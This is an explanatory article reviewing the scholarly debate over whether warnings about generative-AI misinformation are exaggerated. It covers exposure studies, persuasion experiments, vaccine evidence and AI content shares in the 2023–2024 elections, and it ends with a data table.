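# The argument that fears of generative AI misinformation are overblown

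## The warnings about AI misinformation and the researchers who doubted them

Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, came into wide use after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Within months, journalists, officials and AI researchers were warning that it would fill public life with misinformation, meaning false or misleading information, whether or not the person spreading it intends to deceive. A group of academics replied that these fears were overblown, arguing that people accept false claims for reasons that have little to do with how easy the claims are to produce.

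In July 2023, Axios reported in *How AI will turbocharge misinformation* (2023) that many experts saw a near-certain rise in misinformation, and cited estimates that AI might soon generate 99% or more of all information on the internet. A few months earlier, thousands of people had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4, according to *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) from the letter's publisher, the Future of Life Institute. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's leading large language model, a type of system used in chatbots that learns from large amounts of text to write and respond to text. Several signatories interviewed for *Why They're Worried* (2023) put misinformation among the most urgent risks of AI. One of them, the computer scientist Andrew Barto, feared that propagandists would use the technology to "manipulate the political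 landscape".

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum, in *Global Risks 2024* (2024), ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe risk facing the world over the next two years, ahead of extreme weather and war. A World Economic Forum article (2024) tied the ranking to AI, which it described as amplifying distorted information that could destabilise societies. The ranking came from a September 2023 survey of over 1,400 experts, policy-makers and industry leaders, so it records what they feared rather than what had happened. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), an early report on AI and propaganda, also considered demand, cautioning that cutting off the supply of misleading information is a partial solution if the demand for it stays the same.

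That caution was central to the sceptics' case. Felix Simon studies AI and the news at the University of Oxford. Sacha Altay, an experimental psychologist, was at Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism when he wrote much of the work described here. Hugo Mercier is a cognitive scientist at CNRS, the French national research centre, who argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than most of us suppose. Dan Williams, a philosopher then at Cambridge, told Nautilus for *What Is Misinformation Doing to Us?* (2022) that the panic was misguided because the heaviest consumers of misinformation tend to be extreme partisans already. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier applied this outlook to generative AI, but most of the evidence for it is older and concerns falsehoods made without AI.

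### Six beliefs about misinformation

In *Misinformation on Misinformation* (2023), Altay gathered much of that evidence with Manon Berriche of Sciences Po in Paris and Alberto Acerbi, who studies cultural evolution. The three list six common beliefs they consider mistaken. Altay told Kara-Yakoubian (2023), in *New research highlights the misinformation about misinformation research*, that he had become annoyed by the gap between alarmist headlines and researchers' more nuanced findings.

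One misconception, the sceptics argue, is that misinformation is a problem of social media. They say researchers concentrate on social media largely because the data are easy to collect. In May 2022 they searched Google Scholar and found 578 papers with both "fake news" and "social media" in the title, and seven with "fake news" and "television". Politicians reach large audiences through older media too. Cable news channels showed Donald Trump's tweets for a total of 32 hours during the last year of his first term. Rumours also circulated before the internet. In 1969 stories of kidnappers selling women as sex slaves spread through the French city of Orléans.

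The belief that falsehood spreads faster than truth owes much to one article in *Science*, in which Vosoughi and colleagues (2018) found that the truth took about six times as long as falsehood to reach 1,500 people. They studied only contested stories that fact-checkers had rated. This left out the large amount of news that nobody disputes, some of which spreads very widely (a photograph of Lionel Messi with the 2022 World Cup drew 75 million likes on Instagram). Cinelli and colleagues (2020) compared several platforms and found no difference in how news from reliable and questionable sources spread. Altay, Berriche and Acerbi accept the original result for contested stories but object to applying it to other news.

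The researchers also warn against treating likes and shares as evidence of belief. People share false stories to mock them, to vent anger or to show which side they are on. This is sound advice about method, but it leaves open whether the people who shared a story believed it.

Surveys at least ask about belief directly, but the three authors think surveys overstate it. Luskin and colleagues (2018) examined 180 media surveys and found that more than 90% offered no explicit "don't know" or "not sure" option. In their own test, the usual format produced 25% wrong answers. Discouraging guessing reduced this to 16%, and only 5% of respondents were both wrong and confident about it. Surveys are even less reliable for rare behaviour. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, 4% of Americans surveyed by Gharpure and colleagues (2020) said they had drunk or gargled diluted bleach. Litman and colleagues (2020)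 repeated the survey and traced such answers to careless or mischievous respondents, who claimed at a similar rate to have recently suffered a fatal heart attack.

The paper's best evidence against the belief that misinformation strongly influences what people do is a survey by Kim and Kim (2019), who questioned people before and after a rumour spread that Barack Obama was a Muslim. More people believed the rumour afterwards, but almost all of the increase came from those already inclined to dislike Obama, and the rumour had no measurable effect on intentions to vote for him. One rumour about one candidate is thin support for the general claim that misinformation has little influence on behaviour, and other researchers dispute that claim.

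### How much misinformation people see

The sceptics have the most data on the sixth belief, that the internet is rife with misinformation. In the three months before the 2016 US election, the top 20 fake news stories on Facebook drew nearly nine million shares, reactions and comments. Watts and Rothschild (2017) calculated that if each of Facebook's 1.5 billion users had acted on only one item a week, those nine million would make up 0.042% of the total.

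In *Evaluating the Fake News Problem at the Scale of the Information Ecosystem*, Allen, Howland and colleagues (2020) measured time instead of clicks, using data on what Americans watched and read on televisions, computers and phones from 2016 to 2018. News took up at most 14.2% of daily media time, and people got about five times as much of it from television as online. Fake news, defined as content from sources that others had identified as deceptive, made up about 1% of news consumption and 0.15% of all media time, or well under a minute out of somewhat over 400 minutes a day. Cordonier and Brest (2021) found almost the same share in France, 0.16%, and 61% of their participants visited no unreliable source in 30 days.

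Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, found that a small minority of users accounted for most of the exposure to fake news. They linked a panel of 16,442 Twitter accounts to US voter records, sampled posts from the accounts that each person followed, and counted links to 300 fake news sources, meaning outlets that look like news publishers but lack the editorial processes that keep news accurate. These links made up 5.0% of all the political links that could have reached the panel, but 1% of the panel accounted for 80% of that exposure, and 0.1% accounted for almost 80% of the sharing. Excluding the most extreme accounts, the average person's share fell to 1.18%, which the researchers estimated was about ten fake news links actually seen in the last month of the campaign. Older people and conservatives saw more.

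A 2024 review in *Nature* supported the low estimates. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) examined the behavioural research and rejected three popular claims: that average exposure to false and inflammatory content is high, that algorithms are largely responsible for it, and that social media is a primary cause of wider problems such as polarisation. Co-author David Rothschild, an economist at Microsoft, told Undark for *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that people who go to YouTube for baking videos and end up on Nazi websites are "very, very rare". The review is not wholly independent support, because Rothschild and another co-author, Duncan Watts, had also worked on the study by Allen and colleagues.

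The figures depend heavily on what the researchers counted. Both American studies classify publishers rather than individual stories, so a misleading article in a respected newspaper counts as reliable, as does a slanted report on the evening news. *Misinformation on Misinformation* defines misinformation as all false or misleading information, but then cites 0.15%, a figure for a much narrower kind. Allen and colleagues were more careful, writing that consumption data alone cannot show that online misinformation is harmless to democracy. They added that public ignorance may well stem from ordinary news, especially on television, or from people avoiding news altogether.

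Grinberg and colleagues also considered only posts that linked to a page outside Twitter, so they missed doctored photographs and memes posted without a link. Allen and colleagues' data left out YouTube and Twitter, according to *Fake news potent impact may be fake news*, CASW's report of a talk by Watts. Neither study could measure what people forward in private messages. In *False memories to fake news*, Ruiz Iglesias, Benett and colleagues (2026) raise an objection to measuring misinformation by links to unreliable sites that is harder to answer. They argue that professional persuaders avoid outright lies and use selected truths, so a method that looks for plainly false sources may miss the most effective deception.

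Missing data can also lead researchers to overestimate misinformation. Facebook gave researchers only links that users had publicly shared at least 100 times, and Allen and colleagues calculated in 2021 that this threshold makes misinformation look four times as common as it is.

A larger gap in the evidence is geographic. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that they rely mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies with rich and competitive media, and that they cannot rule out worse effects elsewhere. Platforms have also been cutting back the data they share, particularly in the Global South, as the editorial *Misinformed about misinformation* notes, so the gap has become harder to fill. The low figures are therefore reliable for visits and links to known fake news sites in a few rich countries, but nobody has comparable figures for misinformation in the broad sense.

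### Why the sceptics speak of a panic

Even so, public fear far exceeds anything these researchers measured. In polls, Americans have said they worry more about misinformation than about terrorism, racism or climate change. Altay and his co-authors call this a moral panic, a sociologists' term for widespread alarm out of proportion to the threat. Their favourite precedent is Orson Welles's 1938 radio play *The War of the Worlds*. Newspapers reported mass hysteria, and the psychologist Hadley Cantril estimated that a million Americans had believed in the Martian invasion. The historian Brad Schwartz (2015) later concluded that few people had listened to the play and fewer had believed it.

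The psychologist Amy Orben (2020) thinks that such episodes follow a pattern she calls the Sisyphean cycle of technology panics. The public and politicians become alarmed about a new medium and turn to psychologists for answers. The psychologists have no general theory carried over from the last medium, so they start from scratch, and a newer technology arrives before they finish. Orben urges them to recognise their own part in keeping the cycle going, in a passage quoted in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*. *Don't Panic Yet*, written later by Simon and Altay and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, places worries about AI and elections in the same cycle. This history is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it cannot show that the current alarm is mistaken.

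A more specific explanation is the third-person effect, the tendency to think other people are more easily influenced than oneself. In *Misinformation Is a Threat Because (Other) People Are Gullible*, Altay and Acerbi (2023) asked 300 people in Britain and 302 in the United States how serious a threat misinformation is, and how well they, their friends and family, and people in general could recognise it. They measured the effect as the gap between participants' ratings of themselves and of others. Of the five factors they tested, it predicted worry best, with a correlation of 0.28 in Britain and 0.30 in the United States. Correlations for the other four, which included dislike of new technology and a belief that the world is dangerous, ranged from 0.01 to 0.17. About 77% of participants thought people in general were more vulnerable than themselves. Worry was linked to doubts about strangers,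 while confidence in friends and family had no significant bearing on it. In a second experiment, with about 600 new participants, the more worried people were more willing to like and share alarmist headlines about misinformation.

A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation between people, and it does not show whether a low opinion of others causes the worry or results from it. People who worry are not necessarily wrong, and Altay and Acerbi note that some people who think they are harder to fool than others are correct. Their participants were ordinary members of the public, so the result does little to explain why the experts in the World Economic Forum's survey answered as they did.

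Exaggerated alarm can also do harm. Van Duyn and Collier (2019) found in an experiment that reading what politicians and journalists said about fake news lowered people's trust in the media and made them less likely to believe true stories. The philosopher Keith Raymond Harris makes a more general argument in *Higher-order misinformation* (2024). He takes no side on how common misinformation is, but argues that if the sceptics are right, inflated reports of its reach are misinformation about misinformation and have two bad effects.

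The first effect arises because we reasonably treat other people's beliefs as evidence. Suppose a newspaper reports that 45% of Americans think an election was stolen, when many of those respondents were only voicing loyalty to their party. Supporters of the losing candidate who had privately doubted the story now have a reason to take it seriously, so the report helps to make its own figure true. Harris considers the objection that these supporters know their own side is pretending, but finds it too optimistic because few partisans could tell which of their allies were sincere. The second effect is on the other side of a dispute, where people who believe that conspiracy theories drive all opposition to, say, pandemic restrictions will dismiss the opponents who worry about schooling or lost income. Harris measures neither effect. The first is also slightly at odds with the sceptics' own account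 of psychology, because it requires people to change their minds after reading a poll.

The most recent contribution to the debate over panic compares misinformation research with the Satanic panic of the 1980s and 1990s, when American courts convicted innocent daycare workers and others of ritual child abuse, partly on the basis of "recovered" memories. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues searched the academic literature for the word "misinformation" and found 118 papers from 2011 and 3,380 from 2023. The best-established line of work before 2016 came from the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and those around her, who studied how leading questions can distort a witness's memory. Loftus was also a prominent sceptic of the Satanic panic. The comparison treats QAnon, the conspiracy theory about a cabal of child abusers, as the counterpart of that panic, and misinformation researchers as the people trying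 to debunk it, as Loftus did, rather than as new witch-hunters.

They criticize the model that misinformation research inherited from Loftus. They argue that it suited an interrogation room, where one person plants a false suggestion in another's mind, but doesn't suit social media. The evidence linking her work to the later research is a keyword search and some shared concepts, and they acknowledge that later researchers may have chosen the same word independently. They also observe that misinformation researchers often warn of falling trust in institutions but much less often ask whether the institutions have earned that trust.

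## Why the sceptics expect generative AI to change little

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, published in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, Simon, Altay and Mercier address three fears about generative AI: that it will produce more misinformation, make misinformation better, and tailor it to each recipient. They accept that the technology may well do some of this. But they argue that it would have little effect, because most people's resistance to falsehoods never depended on how hard falsehoods were to make.

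### More misinformation

The sceptics' demand-side argument is that how much misinformation people consume depends on how much they want it, so making it cheaper to produce changes little. Extra supply can raise consumption only if people want misinformation that they cannot find, or if there is too little of it to go round. Simon, Altay and Mercier think neither is true. Misinformation was already cheap to make before AI, much of it goes unnoticed, and it is rarely behind a paywall, whereas good journalism often is. People who want misinformation don't need new material either. Someone who wants to hear that an election was stolen will accept almost any story to that effect, because the broad narrative matters more than the details. AI-generated misinformation must also compete for a fixed amount of attention.

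Sceptics argue that people's consumption of misinformation depends more on demand than on supply. The heavy consumers in the exposure studies have the same internet access as everyone else, but they tend to distrust institutions or to be strong partisans. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online all over the world, yet they are more popular in more corrupt countries.

This is a good argument against the idea that more misinformation will change minds by itself, but it is weaker on where the demand for misinformation comes from. Simon, Altay and Mercier say that AI is unlikely to increase that demand. They do not test this, and repeated exposure might create some of the demand.

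### Better misinformation

Photoshop has let people make convincing fake images for decades, but many producers of misinformation don't bother. The three suggest that polish may conflict with other aims, such as seeming authentic or being easy to follow. They also note that journalists and fact-checkers were struggling less with deepfakes (realistic images, video or audio fabricated with AI) than with cheapfakes, which are misleading media made without AI, for example by cropping a real photograph or attaching it to the wrong event. These observations date from 2023, when a good fake still took some effort, so they are weaker evidence of what producers will choose once polish takes none.

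People's news habits are a stronger reason to expect little change. Most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets, so they would seldom see the improved fakes.

A related worry is the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing real evidence as fake because everyone knows that convincing fakes exist. Simon, Altay and Mercier reply that the tactic is older than generative AI. By 2017 Donald Trump was questioning the authenticity of the *Access Hollywood* tape, a recording in which he boasted about groping women. The three researchers acknowledge limited evidence that such denials can help politicians, but think that success depends mainly on partisanship and on how much people already trust the speaker. The Trump example shows that a politician can try this without AI, but it does not rule out that denials will become more believable once everybody has seen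 a good deepfake.

### The 20-to-100 calculation

*Misinformation reloaded?* argues that AI can also make reliable news more appealing, for instance by helping journalists with their work. Because reliable news is so much more common than misinformation, the paper argues, AI would have to increase misinformation's appeal 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news before it helped misinformation more overall.

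The sceptics base this expectation on a model in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (Acerbi, Altay and Mercier, 2022). In the model, 1,000 simulated people receive news, 5% of which is misinformation, defined as anything from sources known for fake, deceptive, low-quality or highly partisan news. On average they accept 60% of the reliable items and 30% of the misinformation, rates taken from experiments. Their information score is the percentage of all news that is reliable and accepted, minus the percentage that is misinformation and accepted. This gives 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 30, or 55.5. If nobody accepted any misinformation, the score would rise by only 1.5 points. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier equate this with raising the acceptance of reliable news by one percentage point. On their stated averages the equivalent rise is nearer 1.6 points, which is still small.

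The 20-to-100 range follows from the same arithmetic. Reliable items outnumber misinformation 19 to one if misinformation makes up 5% of the news, and 99 to one if it makes up 1%. A one-point rise in acceptance of reliable news therefore has 19 to 99 times the effect of a one-point rise in acceptance of misinformation.

A hypothetical reader accepts 50 reliable items for every false one, so about 2% of the items accepted (1 in 51) are false. If AI doubles the appeal of the false items and leaves the rest alone, that share rises to about 4% (2 in 52). If AI also makes the reliable items 2% more appealing, the reader accepts one more reliable item as well, and the two extra items cancel out in the score. But the reader has still accepted twice as many false items as before, and whether the extra reliable item makes up for the extra false one depends on what the two are about.

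Acerbi, Altay and Mercier admit that their model leaves out misinformation that does great harm even if few people believe it. They reply that for each piece of misinformation there could be a piece of reliable information that counters it, so correcting a very harmful falsehood would do as much good as the falsehood does harm. This argument holds only if the correction reaches the same people in time. Williams, also a sceptic, accepts in Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works* that fake news played a role in recent riots in Britain.

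Averages also hide how unevenly people are exposed to misinformation. In the model, some people see far more news than others, but misinformation makes up 5% of everyone's news. But in the Twitter study by Grinberg and colleagues, a small minority of accounts received most of the fake news. If half the news someone accepts is already false, doubling the appeal of the false half would raise its share to two-thirds.

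The ratio also depends on how misinformation is defined. In Undark's *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024), the psychologist Sander van der Linden put misleading health information at perhaps 20% or 30% of what people see in their feeds. At those rates the threshold would fall from between 20 and 100 to between about 2 and 4. A wider definition therefore shrinks the sceptics' margin of safety, although his estimate covers only health information on social media and cannot simply replace the lower figures.

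The model stands up well to one objection, that misinformation feeds on itself. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier tested this by having accepted misinformation lead to more misinformation, as it might with a recommendation algorithm. Misinformation became common relative to reliable news only when this feedback was about 100 times stronger than the matching feedback for reliable news.

### Personalised misinformation

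Microtargeting uses personal data to send different political messages to narrow groups or individuals. Generative AI can write the messages, but Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that it does not make finding and reaching the targets cheaper. They draw on the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue in *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* that AI gives bad actors "a cost reduction, not new capabilities", since distribution was always the bottleneck. A reader commenting on their post objected that AI could personalise a message for one recipient and then keep interacting with that person, which goes beyond reducing costs.

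Tailoring may not make messages much more effective. Research on political advertisements matched to people's personalities had produced mixed results, with small effects at best, and many people pay no attention to such messages. The three sceptics add that language models have no direct information about the people they write for. This premise has held up worst, because some chatbots now remember what their users have told them.

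### How hard it is to change a vote

All of these replies rely on the view that people are hard to persuade, which Mercier has done most to defend. Humans depend on what others tell them, and anyone who believed everything would be easy to exploit. Mercier and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber therefore hold that people have capacities for checking what others say, which they call "epistemic vigilance". As Williams summarises the theory for Hear This Idea, we reject claims that don't fit what we already believe by default, unless the speaker gives an argument we find persuasive or we have reason to think the speaker is well informed and shares our interests. Williams trusts his mother, for example, but not when they are playing poker, because their interests then conflict. On this account, people err more often by distrusting reliable sources than by believing lies, though good arguments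 should still persuade them.

Field experiments on election campaigns support the same conclusion. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing experiments with nine of their own, in which canvassers talked to voters on their doorsteps. Their best guess from the existing studies was that contact within two months of a US general election persuades about one voter in 800. The most optimistic figure they thought the evidence could support was one in 175. Earlier contact sometimes appeared to work, but the effect faded before election day. In one experiment, television advertising produced an immediate gain of about five points, which had disappeared by the later measurement.

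Campaigns persuaded more people where voters had no party label to guide them. In ballot measures, where people vote on a policy instead of a candidate, the average effect was about three points. This matters for AI because much misinformation concerns subjects on which people may have no settled loyalty, such as a new disease or a distant war. Kalla and Broockman also had less evidence on online and television advertising than on personal contact and mail.

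Critics of such experiments complained that they exposed people to too little material. One pollster compared them to testing the effect of a single potato chip on someone's health. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested a whole campaign instead. Acronym, a left-leaning American organisation, spent US$8.9 million over eight months in 2020 on social media advertising against Trump and for Joe Biden in five closely fought states. The researchers compared about 1.7 million voters whom Acronym targeted with about 290,000 whom it deliberately left out. Voters whom the platform could identify received an average of 754 advertisements each, which cost US$4.46 per person.

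The campaign had no detectable effect on overall turnout. It raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump, a gap of 0.7 points that was only just distinguishable from zero. Aggarwal and colleagues could see who voted but not for whom, so the experiment cannot show whether the advertisements changed anyone's choice of candidate. Because Facebook could match only about 60% of the targeted voters to accounts, the effect on those who saw the advertisements may have been somewhat larger.

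The cost per voter supports the point about distribution, because AI could have made Acronym's 536 advertisements more cheaply, but Acronym would still have had to pay to show them. However, both studies measured campaigning by organised political groups, not misinformation, and people may be less resistant to a false story from a trusted friend.

### Reputation and the market for rationalisations

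In a February 2024 essay, Williams made a broader case based on four claims about Western democracies. He argued that online disinformation, meaning misinformation spread with intent to deceive, is not at the root of their political problems, that political persuasion is extremely hard, and that the media are highly competitive and driven by demand. He also argued that the establishment, in which he includes governments, mainstream media and large companies, will have more powerful AI than its opponents.

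Williams adds an argument about competition that the 2023 commentary lacks. Finding an audience is harder than publishing, and he notes that the median YouTube video has forty views and no likes or comments. People return to sources they trust, and rivals have a strong incentive to expose a source that makes things up. A propagandist with an AI system must therefore earn and keep a reputation, and the ability to produce text easily is little help with that. Williams admits that this pressure does not affect outlets whose audiences already despise the mainstream media, because those audiences ignore the debunking. He replies that they already have plenty to read and that AI is unlikely to increase their numbers.

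On access to AI, he points out that GPT-4 would readily debunk Trump's claim that the 2020 election was stolen but would not defend it. He expects the establishment to outdo its opponents at anything they can do with AI. He worries more that powerful institutions will use the technology to drown out dissent.

One reader doubted that the establishment's AI would be much better and, more importantly, that one side's propaganda cancels out the other's. If people mostly see content they agree with, a better pro-vaccine campaign may never reach the audience of an anti-vaccine one. Williams did not rebut this point. He replied that he had not meant to present establishment propaganda as a good thing, only to correct the assumption that AI will help disinformation alone.

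Williams also considers the objection that elections can turn on small margins, so AI need not persuade many people. He replies that this still overestimates how easy persuasion is. The Acronym experiment included roughly half a million people leaning towards each candidate, so its estimated effects amount to about 2,000 more Biden leaners and 1,500 fewer Trump leaners voting across five states. Biden won Arizona, the closest of the five, by about 10,500 votes. Effects of that size could have changed the result in Florida in 2000, where 537 votes decided the presidency.

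The same reader who questioned the claim about propaganda complained that the essay's arguments give reasons to worry less about AI misinformation without showing how much less. Williams called this fair, but objected that alarming articles about AI cite less research and aren't held to the same standard. He is right about the double standard, but his conclusion is still a judgement about what is likely rather than a numerical estimate.

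The sceptics also have to explain why so many people are badly misinformed if misinformation is rare and people are vigilant. Williams (2022) raises this question in *The focus on misinformation leads to a profound misunderstanding* and answers it in *The marketplace of rationalizations* (2022). People want to hold some beliefs for reasons unrelated to truth, such as loyalty to a party, but they cannot believe things at will, so they need justifications that look sound. When many people want the same conclusion, pundits and media companies compete to supply those justifications in return for money, attention and status.

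The theory explains several findings that are hard to explain if people are innocent victims of misinformation. Partisans will pay to avoid hearing the other side's arguments. Supporters who accept a fact-checker's correction of a claim that favoured their party still support the party just as much. Newspapers can also meet partisan demand without printing anything false. Those with mainly Democratic readers give more coverage to Republican scandals, and those with mainly Republican readers give more to Democratic ones. Williams describes his article as speculative, and much of his evidence concerns American partisan media.

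If Williams is right, few people will want a new supply of crude fakes. But his theory also supports the objection, raised by Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues, that low exposure figures don't count misleading arrangements of true facts, which language models are well suited to producing. When his interviewer at Hear This Idea suggested that AI might supply ever more sophisticated justifications to ever smaller groups, Williams said he was not very worried, because people want arguments they can use on outsiders and have little wish to isolate themselves. He did accept that regularly consuming one-sided content can entrench and radicalise people, so demand depends partly on supply.

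### What the 2023 commentary sets aside

Simon, Altay and Mercier credit the low level of misinformation in wealthy democracies partly to journalists, fact-checkers and other experts, so their argument is less reassuring where those institutions are weak or declining. They have little data on other countries, where they think AI might do more harm but might also do more good.

They also say little about chatbots that misinform their users by accident. They expect these tools to mislead people with poor online skills, but see no clear way for the errors of well-meaning users to spread and become a serious risk to society. They note that GPT-4 already avoided many of its predecessors' mistakes, and they expect publishers to keep most AI errors out of the news. In a footnote, they raise the possibility of chatbots that befriend people on social media and then feed them misinformation, but in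 2023 they considered this "entirely speculative" and did not pursue it.

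## Whether misinformation does harm, and what elections have shown

The sceptics' forecast about AI rests on the claim that misinformation of any kind seldom changes what people do. Researchers who think the sceptics understate the harm challenged that claim in *American Psychologist* in 2025, and the two sides have since exchanged replies there. Elections since 2023 provide a different kind of evidence, because they show what happened once anyone could use AI to make fakes.

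### Symptom or cause

In *Why misinformation must not be ignored*, Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2025) set out to rebut the claims that misinformation is too rare to matter and that it has no causal influence on important political or behavioural outcomes. They argue that misinformation is far from negligible under any reasonably inclusive definition. The dispute over rarity is largely about what to count, and the low exposure figures do concern a narrow category. Sander van der Linden, a co-author, told Undark that published estimates may be far too low because nobody can add up what a person sees across several platforms, cable news and conversations with neighbours. He also finds it suspicious that platforms withhold their data, although companies can have other reasons, such as users' privacy.

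In *Misinformation is a symptom*, Altay and Mercier (2026) agree that misinformation should not be ignored and that it shapes the specific form of people's false beliefs, such as the belief that vaccines cause autism. But they deny that it is the cause of what people do, such as refusing a vaccine. They argue that deeper problems like polarisation and widespread mistrust make false claims appealing and also produce the behaviour that others blame on those claims.

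Williams had made a similar case in a 2023 essay, where he objected to the popular picture of misinformation as a disease. The World Health Organization used this picture when it spoke of an "infodemic", as does research that compares false claims to a virus. Williams argued that misinformation is often a symptom of a deeper public malaise, so debunking and censorship will not cure it.

Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause*, reply that social problems lead people to believe false claims, which in turn make the problems worse. They add that any estimate of the total effect must include indirect effects. For example, a false story about vote-counting might change nobody's vote but still lower trust in election officials, which would make the next such story easier to believe. Ecker, Spearing and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation as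 strategy*, argue that misinformation also works as a strategy for eroding shared standards of truth. A study that measures only whether people believed a particular falsehood would miss this erosion.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. In a preprint of the critics' article, Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2024) accepted that misinformation can also be seen as a symptom of deep-seated problems. The two sides still disagree about whether the content of a false belief affects behaviour once someone holds the underlying attitude.

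Altay and Mercier's concession about form is awkward for them, because the form of a belief can decide what a person does. Someone who believed that Congress was about to certify a stolen election had a reason to be at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 that general mistrust of politicians would not have given them. When van der Linden raised the riot in a debate for Undark, Mercier replied that people in a conflict come up with their own reasons for attacking the other side. He had told the programme's host that outlets predicting a rigged vote were meeting a demand, though he accepted that they played a role "at the margin".

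### The evidence from vaccines

Mercier and van der Linden also both cited the best-known vaccine scare as evidence for their side. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield published a paper in *The Lancet* that linked the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine to autism, a link that later research has repeatedly refuted. Mercier said that refusals rose slightly in the first few years, when physicians believed the paper and the media ignored it, and that vaccination rates did not drop at all once heavy coverage began. Van der Linden said that vaccination rates had dropped massively. Undark's notes on the exchange suggest that they were partly talking about different countries. Mercier was drawing on a US study, but in Britain MMR vaccination fell after the paper appeared.

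The fall in MMR uptake in Britain supports the critics, but Mercier could reply that Wakefield's paper only gave people a respectable reason for a reluctance they already felt. Comparing MMR with other childhood vaccines in Britain in those years would help to settle this, because general mistrust should have lowered uptake of all of them, while Wakefield's claim should have lowered uptake of MMR most.

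Experiments avoid this difficulty by controlling who sees what. Loomba and colleagues (2021) compared the effects of recent misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines with those of factual information. Misinformation cut definite intentions to accept a vaccine by 6.2 percentage points in Britain and 6.4 in the United States, with a margin of error of a little over two points, according to a summary by The Communication Initiative. The people it put off had been willing to be vaccinated, and according to the demand-side argument, they would be unlikely to look for anti-vaccine material. Misinformation can therefore do more than confirm existing hostility. But many of them might never have seen the material outside an experiment, and the study measured their intentions rather than whether they got vaccinated.

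ScienceAlert reported on two tests of vaccine headlines with more than 18,700 participants. In the second, headlines that led people to think vaccines could harm their health lowered their intention to get vaccinated, whether or not the headlines were true. This supports the critics' call for a definition of misinformation that includes misleading truths. It also means that counting falsehoods, as both sides often do, may be the wrong way to measure harm.

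Evidence on actual vaccination points the other way, but it is weak. *The difference between COVID-19 vaccine intent and uptake* (2025) compared people's stated intentions in 2020 with later vaccination rates in 46 countries. Vaccination rates exceeded intentions where exposure to misinformation was high and fell short of them where it was low. But countries also differed in vaccine supply and in how hard their governments pushed vaccination. If misinformation had already lowered intentions in the heavily exposed countries by 2020, vaccination rates there had more room to exceed them, and the comparison would miss that effect.

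The size of misinformation's effect depends on which outcome researchers measure. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, describes the effects on beliefs as typically very large and those on attitudes as considerably smaller. In one experiment it cites, people who read a COVID-19 conspiracy theory afterwards trusted institutions less and supported government regulations less than people who had received no information. So misinformation can produce, at least in the short term, some of the mistrust that Altay and Mercier treat as its source.

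The evidence that misinformation does harm is weakest for behaviour. *The gateway (mis)belief model* cites research in which misinformation about climate change made people less likely to sign a petition against global warming. But Adams et al. (2023), in *(Why) Is Misinformation a Problem?*, surveyed work in several disciplines and concluded that nobody had yet reliably shown that misinformation causes harmful behaviour.

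### What would separate the two accounts

Surveys cannot settle whether misinformation is only a symptom of mistrust or also a cause of harmful behaviour, because in either case people who believe false claims about vaccines would refuse them more often. A better test would be to compare equally mistrustful people who saw different amounts of misinformation. If misinformation is only a symptom, those who saw more would give different reasons for their behaviour but behave the same way. If it is also a cause, they would behave differently, and their mistrust would grow. The symptom account also predicts that restoring trust would reduce both interest in false claims and the harmful behaviour, even if just as many false claims were available.

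Testing whether misinformation does harm requires differences in exposure that don't depend on what people already want, records of behaviour as well as intentions, and follow-up over months or years. Researchers cannot ethically feed people dangerous falsehoods for that long, so they would have to rely on accidents, such as a television channel that draws more viewers in some towns because of its place in the cable line-up. A single experiment can also understate the harm, because it misses the cumulative effect of hearing a claim many times, or overstate it, because people who never saw one false story might have found another that served the same purpose. *Disagreement as a way to study misinformation and its effects* (2024) is more pessimistic and argues that no reliable method exists for quantifying these effects, partly because what counts as misinformation depends so much on context.

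Irene Pasquetto, Gabrielle Lim and Samantha Bradshaw, who wrote *Misinformed about misinformation*, think researchers are asking the wrong question and should ask when and how misinformation affects particular communities. They describe a debate conducted in absolutes, in which Facebook either shaped the 2016 election or had no effect on it, and deepfakes either threaten elections or do not. Politicians then treat misinformation as the origin of all evil or as something their rivals invented. One community they mention is migrants from non-Western countries. Both their old and new countries may target them with influence operations that mix false claims with verifiable ones. An average over a whole population would hide the effects on such a group.

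They also point out the harm the polarised debate has done. Since 2016, governments have used misinformation laws to arrest or imprison more than 120 journalists, while lawsuits in the United States have led academic institutions that studied misinformation to close. Their advice fits the vaccine evidence, in which the size of the effect depends on the outcome and the audience, but it is less useful to a government deciding how much to spend on the problem. Mercier told Undark that the issue is which problems to prioritise, and that misinformation should not be near the top of the list.

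### The elections of 2023 and 2024

Nearly half the world's population could vote in the 2023–2024 election cycle, the first since generative AI came into wide use. For their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute paper, Simon and Altay collected AI-content counts from academics, Meta (the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp), and fact-checking and news literacy organisations.

| Place | What the researchers examined | Share made with AI |
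|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | about 1% |
| Meta's platforms, worldwide | Fact-checked misinformation during elections | under 1% |
| Worldwide | 1,695 fact-checks by Logically Facts | 1.35% |
| Bangladesh | Content that professional fact-checkers reviewed | 1.9% (deepfakes) |
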